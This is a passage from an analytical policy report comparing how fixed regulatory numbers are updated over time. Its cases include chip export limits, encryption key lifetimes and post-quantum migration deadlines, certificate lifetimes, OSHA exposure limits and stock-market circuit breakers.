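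A limit on combined performance counts all the chips together, so it addresses the clustering problem that made MTOPS limits ineffective. Twelve million TPP is about 758 H200s. If each performed 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, together they would take just over a year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. Fewer chips fit within the limit as they get faster, so BIS does not have to revise it for each new model.

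The limit applies to a single data centre, or to several that share work over a network. A company could therefore rent 700 H200s in each of ten unconnected data centres, 7,000 chips in total, without exceeding the limit. It would struggle to train one large model on them because the chips could not exchange results quickly enough, but it could easily run copies of a finished model.

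## Expiry dates for encryption keys and certificates

Fast computers, which US officials tried to keep from foreign codebreakers, also threaten American encryption, because anyone with enough computing power can try every possible key. Standards agencies therefore set a last year of use for many encryption algorithms. They can plan these dates sensibly if attackers gain only faster computers, but in 2026 AI models also found new mathematical attacks, whose timing is unpredictable.

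### What one more bit buys

A key is the secret number that an algorithm uses to scramble and unscramble a message. A key of n bits is a string of n digits, each 0 or 1, so it has 2^n possible values. Each added bit doubles the number of possible keys and therefore the work of trying them all.

Cryptographers measure both key length and algorithm strength in bits. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2024) defines an algorithm as having s bits of security strength if breaking it takes 2^s operations. Strength can be much lower than key length if attackers have a shortcut. RSA, a widely used algorithm, relies on the difficulty of splitting a large number into its prime factors, which takes far less work than trying every key. An RSA key of 1,024 bits therefore has a strength of only about 80 bits, and one of 2,048 bits about 112.

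If attackers can carry out 2^a operations today and their computing power doubles every d years, an algorithm of strength s lasts t years:

t = d × (s − a)

This is the crossing-time formula for AI thresholds, with headroom measured in bits, but headroom is much easier to add here. With a doubling every 18 months, 72 extra bits last 108 years, and the longer key barely slows the user down.

### DES and its five-yearly reviews

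In 1977 the US government adopted the Data Encryption Standard (DES), designed by IBM, for unclassified federal data, and banks soon used it too. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, wanted a 48-bit key. The NSA and IBM settled on 56 bits, which allows about 7.2 × 10^16 possible keys.

The cryptographers Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman objected that year that the key was too short. They described a $20 million machine with a million chips, each testing a million keys a second, that could try every key in about 20 hours. In 1993 the cryptographer Michael Wiener published a design for a $1 million machine that would find a key in three and a half hours on average.

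In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 to crack keys for the Data Encryption Standard (DES). It tried about 90 billion keys a second and found the right one in 56 hours, after searching a quarter of the possible keys.

Officials had to review DES every five years. They renewed it in 1983, 1988, 1993 and 1999, the last time 15 months after the foundation's machine had broken it. By then the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, allowed plain DES only in older systems and told everyone else to use Triple DES, which applies DES three times. NIST withdrew DES in May 2005. The update lag was 28 years if Diffie and Hellman were right in 1977 that the key was too short, or almost seven if it became too short only when the foundation built its machine.

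The reviewers had the power to end DES sooner, but they had no replacement ready. Before the 1988 renewal, the NSA wanted to stop endorsing DES and offer secret algorithms in sealed chips. Banks that had invested in DES equipment objected, and the standards agency kept DES. In 1993 NIST wrote that it would consider stronger alternatives at the next review, but it did not start looking for a successor until 1997. The Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) followed in November 2001.

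Reviewers who feared disruption could also put off acting, because until 1997 the case against DES consisted of designs and cost estimates, and nobody had publicly broken an actual message. But computers became about ten times faster between reviews, so the absence of a public break by 1993 was a poor reason to expect DES to stay safe for another five years.

### NIST's last years of use

NIST's 2005 key management guidelines grouped algorithms by strength and set end dates for the weaker groups years in advance. Agencies and suppliers could plan for the change, and an old algorithm would stay in use past its date only if someone decided to keep it.

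NIST has still moved the dates. The table gives them for public-key algorithms, which let two parties communicate securely without first sharing a secret.

| Strength | Example | Last year in the 2005 guidelines | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 bits | 1,024-bit RSA | 2010 | 2013 for new signatures |
| 112 bits | 2,048-bit RSA | 2030 | 2035, in a 2024 draft |
| 128 bits | 3,072-bit RSA, 256-bit elliptic curves | None | 2035, in the same draft |

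NIST gave 1,024-bit keys three more years because many organisations were not ready. The extension was risky but fairly well informed. In December 2009 researchers had factored a 768-bit number and estimated that factoring a 1,024-bit number would be about a thousand times harder. They advised phasing out 1,024-bit keys within three to four years, and NIST's new deadline fell at the end of that period.

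The 112-bit date changed for a different reason, the threat from quantum computers. A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve algorithms using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994, and modestly longer keys would not prevent this. No such machine is known to exist. In 2024 NIST published three standards designed to resist such attacks, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message or wrote a program.

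NIST had planned to ban 112-bit public-key algorithms from 1 January 2031. In the November 2024 draft, Moody and colleagues proposed only to "deprecate" them from that date, meaning that organisations may keep using them if they accept the risk. Organisations will be moving to quantum-resistant algorithms around then anyway, and a strict ban would push some to switch twice. NIST kept the 2030 deadline for ciphers of the same strength that are less vulnerable to quantum computers.

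NIST's draft would ban the stronger public-key algorithms after 2035 without deprecating them first. In a mailing-list reply to Moody (2024), *NISTIR 8647, Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards*, Mike Gardiner found it odd that an algorithm could count as acceptable until a few months before the ban. He suggested deprecating them all in 2030 or 2033.

### The dates now in force

According to Encryption Consulting, NIST had not finalised the draft by mid-2026, and the draft is only guidance. The binding dates for federal agencies come from two other documents. President Trump signed Executive Order 14412 on 22 June 2026 (Federal Register, 2026), and two days later the White House budget director issued a memo, *Execution of the Migration to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Vought, 2026). Military and intelligence systems follow a separate policy, which the NSA (2026) summarised in October.

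| Systems | What has to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New commercial national security systems | Support quantum-resistant algorithms | From 2027 |
| Older national security systems that cannot support them | Leave service | By 2030 |
| Most important civilian federal systems | Switch how they agree on keys | 31 December 2030 |
| The same | Switch digital signatures | 31 December 2031 |
| Remaining civilian federal systems | Switch fully, depending on risk and available products | 2035 |

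The order brings the deadline for key agreement on the most important federal systems forward from 2035 to 2030, but the rest of the government still has until 2035. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, describes the change more broadly as bringing the federal deadline forward to 2030. The order also gives procurement officials until 19 December 2026 to propose a rule that would require contractors to comply by the end of 2030.

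Key agreement comes first because an adversary can record encrypted messages today and decrypt them once it has a quantum computer. A forged signature is useful only while somebody still trusts the algorithm. Moody and colleagues use Mosca's theorem to work out when to start switching. If data must stay secret for X years and switching takes Y years, an organisation must begin before X + Y exceeds Z, the number of years until a quantum computer can break the old algorithm.

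A hospital that has to protect its records for 20 years and needs five years to switch should therefore start 25 years ahead. If the machine arrives in 2040, the hospital should have started in 2015, nine years before NIST published the replacements. Even if the hospital meets the deadline at the end of 2030, an eavesdropper in 2040 can read records it sent just before then, which will still need ten more years of secrecy.

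### When an algorithm loses 42 bits at once

Suppose an attacker has the budget of the 1998 DES machine, which could search 2^56 keys in about nine days, and computing power doubles every 18 months. By the formula, a 112-bit algorithm would last 84 years from 1998, until 2082. An attacker with a thousand times the money could search keys ten bits longer, and so could break the algorithm 15 years earlier. NIST can argue about the budget and the doubling time, but errors in either shift the date gradually, and officials can track improvements in computing.

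A mathematical discovery lowers s itself. In July 2026 Anthropic announced that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found a better attack on HAWK, a signature scheme that NIST was considering as a standard. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the estimated cost of attacking one version, HAWK-512, fell from 2^150 operations to 2^108 after about 60 hours of work by the model. Steady growth in computing power, at one bit every 18 months, would have taken 63 years to offset the same 42 bits. If a 112-bit algorithm lost 42 bits, its expiry date in the example would move from 2082 to 2019.

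HAWK-512 remained impractical to attack, and Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) notes that the work affected no system in use. The result still shows why a fixed final year of use cannot guard against this kind of attack. NIST could have allowed for the loss of 42 bits by requiring more strength at the outset, but nobody knew beforehand how many bits would be lost or that the attack would come in 2026.

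A longer key may not be the right response. On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on the mathematics of lattices, the grids of points that ML-KEM and ML-DSA rely on. The attack would need a quantum computer. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that breaking even the smallest versions of the two standards this way would take far more than 2^1000 operations, vastly more than older attacks need. The advance is in how fast that number grows when designers enlarge the lattice in a certain way.

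As a simplified example, if an attack on a lattice of size n takes 2^n operations, doubling n from 256 to 512 adds 256 bits of strength. If it takes n^(log2 n) operations, the same doubling raises the strength from 64 bits to 81, a gain of only 17. The second formula has the general shape of Anthropic's result but leaves out the enormous constants that make the real attack impractical. Against such an attack, a bigger lattice would add much less protection than designers had counted on, and they might need different mathematics. ML-KEM and ML-DSA reach higher security levels differently, by adding components of a fixed size.

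CIRG expects researchers to improve the attack soon but can't say whether the improvements will reduce the resources needed to break the standards. It advises organisations to keep switching from the old algorithms, because a quantum computer could break those with far fewer resources.

### The warning of December 2026

Two days after Anthropic's papers, the NSA (2026) announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". It told operators of national security systems to speed up the switch immediately but gave no new date. The NSA and two other agencies said in a joint statement, quoted by Otto, that they saw no "immediate and widespread threat".

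These discoveries are separate from the lattice papers. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that Ollie Whitehouse of Britain's NCSC called the main discovery new and valid. He would not name the algorithms or say whether the attack needed a quantum computer.

*NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Filippo Valsorda, who infers that 256-bit elliptic curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. He also thinks the attack runs on ordinary computers, since officials mentioned no breakthrough in building quantum ones. He adds that RSA might work as a stopgap, but officials have not confirmed any of these claims.

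If Valsorda is right, NIST's table ranks the two algorithms in the wrong order. The draft would leave 256-bit curves acceptable until the end of 2035, because they count as having 128-bit security, and deprecate 2,048-bit RSA five years earlier. A 2030 deadline would also be much too late for systems that rely on the curves. The government chose these dates with quantum computers in mind, but an attack that runs on ordinary computers would leave the affected systems insecure whether or not quantum computers arrive.

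On 3 December, NIST (2026) said it was confident in its post-quantum standards, the replacements for older algorithms. The published evidence supports that confidence, since the lattice attack is far from practical. NIST was less certain about timing. It urged organisations to "aggressively accelerate" the switch and said projections urgently needed to be re-evaluated in light of what AI can now do.

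Organisations can prepare for an unexpected attack by making algorithms easy to replace. Cryptographers call this agility, and NIST's *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (2025) describes it as replacing an algorithm while keeping systems secure and running. In his memo, Vought recommends choosing algorithms in a configuration file, so that administrators can change them without waiting for new software. The gain could be large, because Moody and colleagues estimate that a new standard usually takes 10 to 20 years to reach full use.

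The NSA warns that some devices check the signatures on their own software with an algorithm that is hard or impossible to update after purchase, which limits their agility. A wrong choice of algorithm therefore lasts as long as the device. For such equipment, the rule on new purchases from January 2027 may matter more than any date in the 2030s.

Combining an old algorithm with a new one also helps, since an attacker must then break both. CIRG encourages combinations that rest on different mathematics, while Vought calls them a "resource-intensive stopgap". The events of late 2026 favour CIRG's view, at least for sensitive data, because within a week cryptographers learned of a theoretical weakness in the replacement algorithms and an undisclosed weakness in something already in use.

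### Website certificates, from 398 days to 47

A website certificate links a domain name to a public key, so a browser can tell whether it has reached the real site. Companies called certificate authorities issue these certificates, and browsers warn users away from a site whose certificate has expired.

In April 2025 the CA/Browser Forum, where certificate authorities and browser makers agree on common rules, adopted Apple's proposal to cut the maximum life of a certificate in three steps. No member voted against it, and five certificate authorities abstained. The forum also shortened how long an authority can rely on an earlier check that the customer controls the domain.

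| Certificates issued from | Maximum life | Reuse of a domain check |
|---|---|---|
| Before 15 March 2026 | 398 days | 398 days |
| 15 March 2026 | 200 days | 200 days |
| 15 March 2027 | 100 days | 100 days |
| 15 March 2029 | 47 days | 10 days |

The odd numbers allow for late renewal. Forty-seven days is one long month of 31 days, plus 15 days and one spare.

Browser makers hold most of the power in this forum. In 2019 certificate authorities voted down a proposal to cut the maximum certificate lifetime from 825 days to about 398. Apple then announced that its browser would reject certificates with longer lifetimes if they were issued from September 2020. The authorities had to comply, since few customers would buy a certificate that didn't work on iPhones.

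Supporters of shorter certificate lifetimes point out that a certificate can become unreliable after it is issued. The domain may have changed hands since the authority checked it, or a thief may have copied the site's private key. The authority can revoke the certificate, but browsers do not reliably detect this. If revocation fails and the theft happens at a random moment in the certificate's life, the thief can use a 398-day certificate for another 199 days on average and a 47-day one for about 24.

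Shorter certificate lifetimes also speed up the retirement of a broken algorithm. Once certificate authorities stop using it, the last certificate that relies on it expires within 47 days instead of 13 months. This shortens only the last stage of the switch, because browsers and authorities must first support a replacement.

The main objection to shorter certificate lifetimes is the extra work of renewal. An organisation with 1,000 certificates has to make about 920 renewals a year if each lasts 398 days, and about 7,800 if each lasts 47. Software can handle renewals automatically on most web servers, but some older network equipment needs a person to install each certificate, and one missed renewal can take a service offline. A 47-day lifetime also doesn't prevent a thief from using a key on the day it is stolen.

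The forum responded to this objection by giving site owners 11 months before the first step and almost four years before the last. Each step makes manual renewal a little harder. The pace therefore depends on how quickly site owners can automate, whereas NIST sets its dates by what attackers may be able to do.

The 200-day limit took effect on schedule in March 2026. DigiCert, a large certificate authority, had announced that it would stop issuing longer certificates three weeks before then. The change had little immediate effect on site owners, because existing certificates stayed valid and the first ones issued under the new limit did not expire until about 1 October. An organisation that renewed on 14 March 2026 can keep its certificate until mid-April 2027. By then the limit will be 100 days, so the organisation will skip the 200-day step and have to renew four times as often.

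## Workplace chemical limits and stock-market trading halts

The maximum life of a website certificate gets shorter on dates that browser makers and certificate authorities agreed in advance. US limits on chemicals in workplace air have no such timetable, and most have stayed the same since 1971 because the law makes each change slow and easy to challenge. The triggers that halt trading on US stock exchanges also went badly out of date, but since 1998 they have risen and fallen with the market.

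### Limits copied from a 1968 list

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) sets limits on the concentration of substances in the air workers breathe, usually averaged over an eight-hour shift. The 1970 act behind these limits gave OSHA two years to adopt existing standards without hearings or public comment, and in 1971 it adopted about 425 limits this way. Most came from rules for government contractors, which had copied a 1968 list by the American Conference of Governmental Industrial Hygienists (ACGIH), a private organisation of specialists from government agencies and universities.

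ACGIH updates its recommendations every year, but to change a limit OSHA must publish a proposal, take comments and hold a hearing if anyone asks for one. In the 17 years to 1988, it issued rules for only 24 substances under this procedure. At that rate, it would have needed about 300 years to deal with 428. Multinational Monitor (1992) quoted an estimate that a standard usually took five years.

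In June 1988 OSHA therefore proposed to revise hundreds of limits in a single rule, choosing substances for which ACGIH recommended a new or stricter limit. The final rule came out in January 1989 and covered 428 substances. It lowered the limits for 212 and set the first limits for another 164. OSHA estimated that the rule would prevent 55,000 illnesses and 683 deaths a year.

### Why the court struck the revision down

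Industry groups sued, arguing that OSHA had too little evidence for so many limits. The AFL-CIO, the main US federation of trade unions, sued because it thought the limits were too weak. Its safety director, Peg Seminario, complained that OSHA "treated all chemicals the same". In July 1992 a federal appeals court in Atlanta struck down the whole rule in *American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations v. OSHA* (available on Justia).

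The judges agreed that OSHA could cover many substances in one rule, use ACGIH's list to choose them and rely on outside experts. But they held that OSHA had to support each limit with its own evidence. Under a 1980 Supreme Court decision about benzene, OSHA had to show that workers faced a significant risk at existing exposure levels and that a lower limit was needed to reduce it. The 1970 act also required each limit to be technically and economically feasible for the industries it affected.

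The court expected OSHA to estimate the risk of harm or explain its judgement, but not to calculate an exact probability. For most substances, OSHA had summarised a few studies and then announced a limit. The limit for bismuth telluride appeared to be based on one study, in which animals showed almost no effects at several times the permitted concentration. OSHA cited no studies for aluminium welding fumes.

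Some limits were too weak by OSHA's own estimates. It expected 40 extra deaths for every 1,000 workers exposed at the new limit for vinyl bromide, which causes cancer. Its only explanation was that it lacked the time and staff for a detailed analysis.

The court's main example on feasibility was perchloroethylene, a dry-cleaning solvent, for which OSHA had set a limit of 25 parts per million (ppm). To check whether dry cleaners could afford this, OSHA compared their costs with the sales and profits of the whole "personal services" sector, which also included barbers, funeral homes and photography studios. Dry cleaners said the true burden was more than ten times OSHA's estimate. OSHA did no analysis for factories that used the solvent to degrease metal. The union thought a limit of 10 ppm might be feasible, while the industry said even 25 was not. The judges wrote that they could not tell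 from OSHA's evidence who was right.

The court readily believed that OSHA could not have analysed 428 substances in detail in the time it had allowed itself, and accepted that a single rule might have been the only practical way to make a "much needed revision". But it said only Congress could authorise this shortcut.

This was a reasonable reading of the act, but it had a perverse result. The 1971 limits came back into force, although OSHA had adopted them without showing significant risk or feasibility for any substance, because the act exempted those first limits from the test it applied to every later improvement. Even if OSHA had won, many old limits would have stayed in place, because the revision had not considered 168 other substances in OSHA's tables (OSHA, 1993).

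### Nineteen years for silica

Congress did not authorise OSHA to update many limits at once, and the agency went back to regulating one substance at a time. Ten years after the ruling, a House subcommittee was still holding a hearing called *Reaching a Consensus to Update OSHA's Permissible Exposure Levels* (House Committee on Education and the Workforce, 2002).

OSHA's rule on silica shows how long a new limit can take. Cutting stone or concrete releases silica dust, which scars the lungs and can cause cancer. In 1974 NIOSH, the government's research institute for workplace health, recommended a limit of 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. OSHA put a new silica rule on its agenda in 1997. A draft later spent two and a half years under review at the White House. OSHA published its proposal in 2013 and the final rule in March 2016, setting the limit that NIOSH had recommended 42 years earlier.

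Silica was an extreme case, but GAO found in 2012 that the safety and health standards OSHA had issued since 1981 took more than seven years on average to develop.

In 2015, OSHA's head, David Michaels, called the chemical exposure limits the agency still enforces "dangerously out of date" and said they did not protect workers, according to ISHN's *OSHA* (2015). About 95% had not changed since 1971. In *Chemical Management and Permissible Exposure Limits (PELs)* (OSHA, 2014), the agency had already asked the public for more efficient ways to manage chemical exposure.

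OSHA also publishes tables that set its own limits beside those of California, NIOSH and ACGIH. Safety News Alert's *OSHA releases revised PEL tables with new voluntary limits* quotes OSHA's head advising employers who want safe workplaces to use the figures in these tables.

One example is n-hexane, a solvent in some glues and cleaning products that can damage the nerves. OSHA's limit is 500 ppm, the same as in ACGIH's 1968 list, but ACGIH and NIOSH now recommend 50 ppm. The 1989 rule also cut OSHA's limit to 50 ppm, but the court struck the rule down. A factory with 400 ppm in its air therefore complies with OSHA's limit while exposing workers to eight times the level ACGIH recommends. California enforces its own limit of 50 ppm.

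### Trading halts set in points

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies' shares, fell 508 points, or almost 23%. Trading systems could not handle the volume of orders, and the next day several exchanges suspended trading without coordinating. A presidential task force recommended planned halts, known as circuit breakers, that would apply to all the markets at once.

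The exchanges introduced market-wide trading halts in October 1988. If the Dow fell 250 points (about 12%) below the previous day's close, trading would stop for an hour, and if it fell 400 points (about 19%), for two hours. The government working group that recommended the triggers expected quarterly reviews to keep them near 12% and 20% as share prices changed.

The exchanges did not change the triggers for more than eight years, while the Dow tripled. By July 1996, a 250-point fall was a drop of only 4.5%. The Los Angeles Times' *SEC Urges Markets to Ease Circuit Breakers* reported that year that the SEC, which must approve the exchanges' rules, had urged them to reserve halts for declines of "historic proportions". In January 1997, the SEC approved new triggers of 350 and 550 points. With the Dow at about 6,813, these equaled drops of 5.1% and 8.1%, less than half the percentage falls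 that the original triggers had required.

They lasted nine months before the market reached them. The Dow closed at 7,715 on Friday 24 October 1997, so on the following Monday the triggers were:

350 / 7,715 = 4.5%

550 / 7,715 = 7.1%

Worries about Asian economies pushed the Dow down 350 points by 2:36 that Monday afternoon, and trading stopped until 3:06. By 3:30 the Dow was down 550 points, and the exchanges closed for the day, 30 minutes early. In percentage terms, the fall was less than a third as large as the one in 1987, and on Tuesday the Dow rose 4.7%. Triggers matching the original 12% and 19% would have been about 926 and 1,466 points.

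The SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998) concluded that neither halt had been necessary. The Dow had fallen by as much as 4.5% on 11 earlier days since 1945, and most firms told SEC staff that trading had been orderly.

The second trigger may have made the fall worse. Traders who expect the market to close have a reason to sell before it does, and their selling brings the closure nearer. Economists call this the magnet effect. Large US shares fell 0.10% a minute after trading resumed, compared with 0.03% a minute in the hour and a half before the first halt. The SEC's staff thought this was consistent with a magnet effect but did not draw a firm conclusion from one afternoon.

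### From points to percentages

Within days of the halts, New York Stock Exchange chairman Richard Grasso said he would consider percentage triggers, according to the Los Angeles Times (1997). The SEC approved them in April 1998, less than six months later.

| Approved | Triggers | Size of the fall | How the triggers change |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 and 400 Dow points | 12% and 19%, shrinking to 4.5% and 7% by July 1996 | New rule |
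| January 1997 | 350 and 550 Dow points | 5.1% and 8.1%, shrinking to 4.5% and 7.1% by October 1997 | New rule |
| April 1998 | Percentage falls in the Dow | 10%, 20% and 30% | Recalculated every quarter |
| May 2012 | Percentage falls in the S&P 500 | 7%, 13% and 20% | Recalculated every day |

Under the 1998 rules, the exchange converted the percentages into points at the start of each quarter, using the Dow's average close in the previous month. For up to three months, the triggers could still drift from the intended percentages. If the average was 10,000, for instance, the 10% trigger was 1,000 points. If the Dow then slid to 8,000 during the quarter, trading would stop only after a one-day fall of 12.5%.

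The 2012 rules ended this drift by measuring each fall against the previous day's close. They also replaced the Dow with the S&P 500, an index of about 500 large companies. The percentages changed because of the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when share prices dropped 9% and rebounded without reaching the 10% trigger. Indexing had kept that trigger at 10% of the market's value, but the exchanges and the SEC still had to decide whether 10% was the right figure.

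The market first reached the new triggers in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread. Trading stopped for 15 minutes on the 9th, 12th, 16th and 18th, each time after a fall of 7%. Prices went on falling after every halt, reaching lows of 8.0%, 9.6%, 12.2% and 9.8% below the previous close. If prices had moved the same way under the old 10% trigger, there would have been one halt instead of four.

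The exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market. The SEC's *Self-Regulatory Organizations; New York Stock Exchange LLC; Notice of Filing* (2022) found no sign of harm but called the evidence of calming inconclusive, because share prices usually swing less as the day goes on and three of the halts came at or near the opening. The SEC nevertheless made the triggers permanent. It also approved a requirement that the exchanges report on any future halt within six months and review the rules whenever the market falls by more than 5%.

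### China's four days

China introduced percentage triggers for trading halts on 4 January 2016. If the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen, rose or fell by 5%, trading stopped for 15 minutes. At 7%, it stopped for the rest of the day.

The index reached both triggers on the first day and again on 7 January. Tang (2016) reported that on 7 January it fell 5% within about 12 minutes of the opening. Trading stopped for 15 minutes, and the fall reached 7% two minutes after trading resumed. Investors could trade for about 14 minutes that day. That evening the regulator suspended the system, according to BOFIT's *Chinese stock markets nosedive* (2016).

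These triggers were percentages from the start, so they could not go out of date as the Dow's had, but they were too low for such a volatile market. Shanghai Daily's *Circuit breaker may have exacerbated markets plunge* cites a count by Ping An Securities of 11 days in 2015 on which the CSI 300 moved by more than 7%. The S&P 500 has fallen that far during a trading day only 16 times since 1962, according to the exchanges' study of the March 2020 halts. The Chinese count includes rises as well as falls, but that can't account for most of the difference. The two Chinese triggers were also close together. After the first halt, a further fall of two percentage points closed the market, whereas in the United States a further fall of six points leads only to another 15-minute halt.

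China's regulator said the halts had sped up the slump through a magnet effect but were not its main cause (Shanghai Daily's *Regulator dumps circuit breaker*). Researchers disagree about the magnet effect. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, built a model in which prices swing more and trading surges as the market nears a trigger, and found support for it in market data. *Do Circuit Breakers Impede Trading Behavior?* found no magnet effect between China's two triggers, and *Circuit breakers and market quality* found that US traders held back just before the halts of March 2020.

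Two days of halts in China and four in the United States are too few to settle whether halts have a magnet effect. But even without one, China's triggers could not have worked as an emergency measure, because the market would have reached them so often in the previous year.

The Chinese experience led an SEC advisory subcommittee to suggest in 2016 that the first US trigger be raised back to 10%. The SEC kept it at 7%. The exchanges had argued that after the halts in March 2020, prices settled at various levels instead of falling to the second trigger at 13%. This is some evidence against the idea that prices are drawn towards the second trigger, but it is little evidence about the first, which the subcommittee wanted to raise.

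### Why the same method does not work for chemicals

A trading halt is meant to interrupt an unusually large fall in the market. A percentage measures a fall relative to the market's starting level, which a fixed number of points could only approximate. The starting level is public and changes every trading day, so the exchanges can recalculate the triggers without exercising judgement.

Nothing comparable exists for a chemical. N-hexane is as toxic as it was in 1971, but the evidence about how much of it people can safely breathe has changed. Somebody has to judge what each new study means for the limit.

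ACGIH's annual list is the nearest thing to an index. A law that tied OSHA's limits to the list would keep them current, but a private body with different criteria would then set them. ACGIH has explained that some of its values protect against damage to health and others against irritation or nuisance, whereas OSHA must show a significant risk and consider what each industry can achieve.

The S&P 500 also comes from a private company, and the SEC accepted it even though no regulator oversees how the company calculates it. But the company reports only how far the market has fallen, and the SEC decides how large a fall should stop trading. If OSHA's limits followed ACGIH's list, ACGIH would be choosing the limits.

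The two changes also met very different resistance. The exchanges wanted higher triggers, and switching to percentages did not require anyone to buy equipment. A lower chemical limit can require thousands of employers to install ventilation or change solvents, and any of them can challenge it in court. The SEC had to justify the percentages only when it approved them, not each time the exchanges recalculated the triggers, whereas OSHA has to prove its case again for every substance.

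## How the ways of updating a number compare

US stock exchanges recalculate their trading triggers every day, while OSHA has needed decades to change the limit for a single chemical. Most other numbers fall between these extremes. In the table, a number errs towards laxity if it allows more risk than its makers intended, and towards strictness if it imposes burdens that add little safety.

| Number | Who can change it | Procedure | Update lag | Erred towards |
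|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal patch deadline, 14 days | CISA | Directive to agencies | 6 to 61 months | Laxity |
| GDPR breach report, 72 hours | European Parliament and Council | Amendment | Over 12 months so far | Strictness |
| AI Act start date for high-risk duties, August 2026 | European Parliament and Council | Amendment | 15 months | Strictness |
| AI Act compute threshold, 10^25 FLOP | European Commission | Delegated power | 23 months so far | Both |
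| Computer export limit, 7,000 MTOPS | US president | Delegated power | About 2 years | Strictness |
| MTOPS as a measure | United States with allied governments | International agreement | Over 5 years | Both |
| AI chip limit with a connection-speed test | BIS | Delegated power | 12 months | Laxity |
| DES key, 56 bits | NIST | Review every five years | 7 to 28 years | Laxity |
| 1,024-bit RSA, last year of use | NIST | Timetable, extended once | 3 years | Laxity |
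| Website certificates, 398 days | CA/Browser Forum | Timetable | 11 to 47 months | Laxity |
| N-hexane in workplace air, 500 ppm | OSHA | Rulemaking, open to challenge in court | Almost 38 years so far | Laxity |
| Dow triggers, 250 and 400 points | Exchanges, with SEC approval | New rule, then indexing | 21 months to 9 years | Strictness |
| Chinese triggers, 5% and 7% | Market regulator | Suspension | 4 days | Strictness |

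Most of these lags have a definite end but a debatable start. CISA's lag is six months if it starts with the directive of June 2026, and 61 months if it starts in November 2021, when the agency's figures already showed attackers using half of all exploited flaws within two days. The GDPR lag runs from the Commission's proposal in November 2025. A company that always found the 72-hour deadline unworkable would count from May 2018, when the regulation began to apply, and a privacy campaigner might deny that the deadline is too strict.

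The lag for the EU's compute threshold starts with DeepSeek-R1, a capable model that probably fell below it, though anyone who regards the threshold as a rough first filter could say that it still fits. The lag for the Dow triggers could start in July 1996, by which time they were badly out of date, or in early 1989, when the quarterly reviews that should have raised them were due to begin. Either way, it ends in April 1998, because the triggers approved in 1997 were also too low.

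The evidence for two other starting dates is disputed. The computer export limit became too strict in 1997 according to the Stanford projection, which GAO doubted. The n-hexane date is January 1989, when OSHA chose 50 ppm, but a court later threw out the whole revision for lack of evidence.

The remaining lags start with the standards bodies' missed date of April 2025, NIST's original end date for 1,024-bit RSA, the certificate vote of April 2025 and GAO's 2000 report criticizing MTOPS. The gap in the chip limit existed from the day BIS published the limit.

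The longest lags, for n-hexane and DES, both belong to numbers that were too lax. A company that loses sales to a strict limit notices at once and can lobby against it, while a worker with slowly worsening nerve damage may never connect it to a limit. CISA and BIS corrected lax numbers much faster, but both could see an adversary exploiting the gap, and neither needed a vote. These 13 numbers were chosen because something interesting happened to them, so the pattern is suggestive at best.

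A pressing reason to act mattered more than the power to act quickly. The Commission could have changed the compute threshold by itself but didn't. Parliament and the Council, using the supposedly slow route, postponed the high-risk duties eight months after the Commission proposed the delay, because the duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August 2026. The proposal for a 96-hour reporting deadline dates from the same month as the proposed delay but is still under negotiation, and nothing takes effect on a set date if the legislators fail to agree.

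### Seven ways judged on four criteria

| Way of updating | Speed | Predictability | Resistance to lobbying | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | Slow, unless a date forces a vote | High between amendments | Low, since members can trade the number for something else | Strongest |
| Delegated power | Fast if the agency wants to act | Low | Varies with the agency | Good if the statute clearly covers the number |
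| Indexing | Immediate | High if the measure moves smoothly | High once the formula is law | Good for public data, weak for a private body's judgement |
| Scheduled review | Slow and often late | Known date, unknown result | Low | Strong |
| Sunset clause | Forces a vote by a set date | Low as expiry approaches | Low, since anyone who can block renewal can bargain | Strong until it lapses |
| List the rule refers to | Days | Low for any one entry | Fairly high, if the criteria are factual | Good if the rule states the criteria |
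| Timetable of future values | No wait at each step | Highest | High until a step starts to hurt | As strong as the original rule |

Indexing is the best method where it is possible, but it seldom is. It needs a published measure of what the rule covers, a publisher with no stake in the result, and a purpose that stays the same as the measure changes. The stock exchanges had all three, but even with indexing, somebody has to choose the percentage.

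A list is nearly as quick. Lobbyists have little to argue over when the criterion is whether attackers have used a particular flaw. But a list needs staff to maintain it every day. In Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share information about attacks, said that CISA was issuing fewer alerts and that NIST now added context to only some vulnerabilities. He blamed cuts in staff and money. An agency that falls behind on its list in effect relaxes the rule without a vote.

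A timetable works if its drafters can forecast what they are regulating. Site owners largely control how fast they automate certificate renewals, but in 2024 NIST could not have forecast the discoveries of late 2026.

### Reviews that change something

Governments have promised for decades to keep old rules current. McCray, Oye and Petersen (2010), in *Planned adaptation in risk regulation*, looked for US programmes that had done so. They used the term "planned adaptation" only for programmes that had committed in advance to re-evaluate an existing policy from scratch and had tried systematically to gather new evidence for that re-evaluation.

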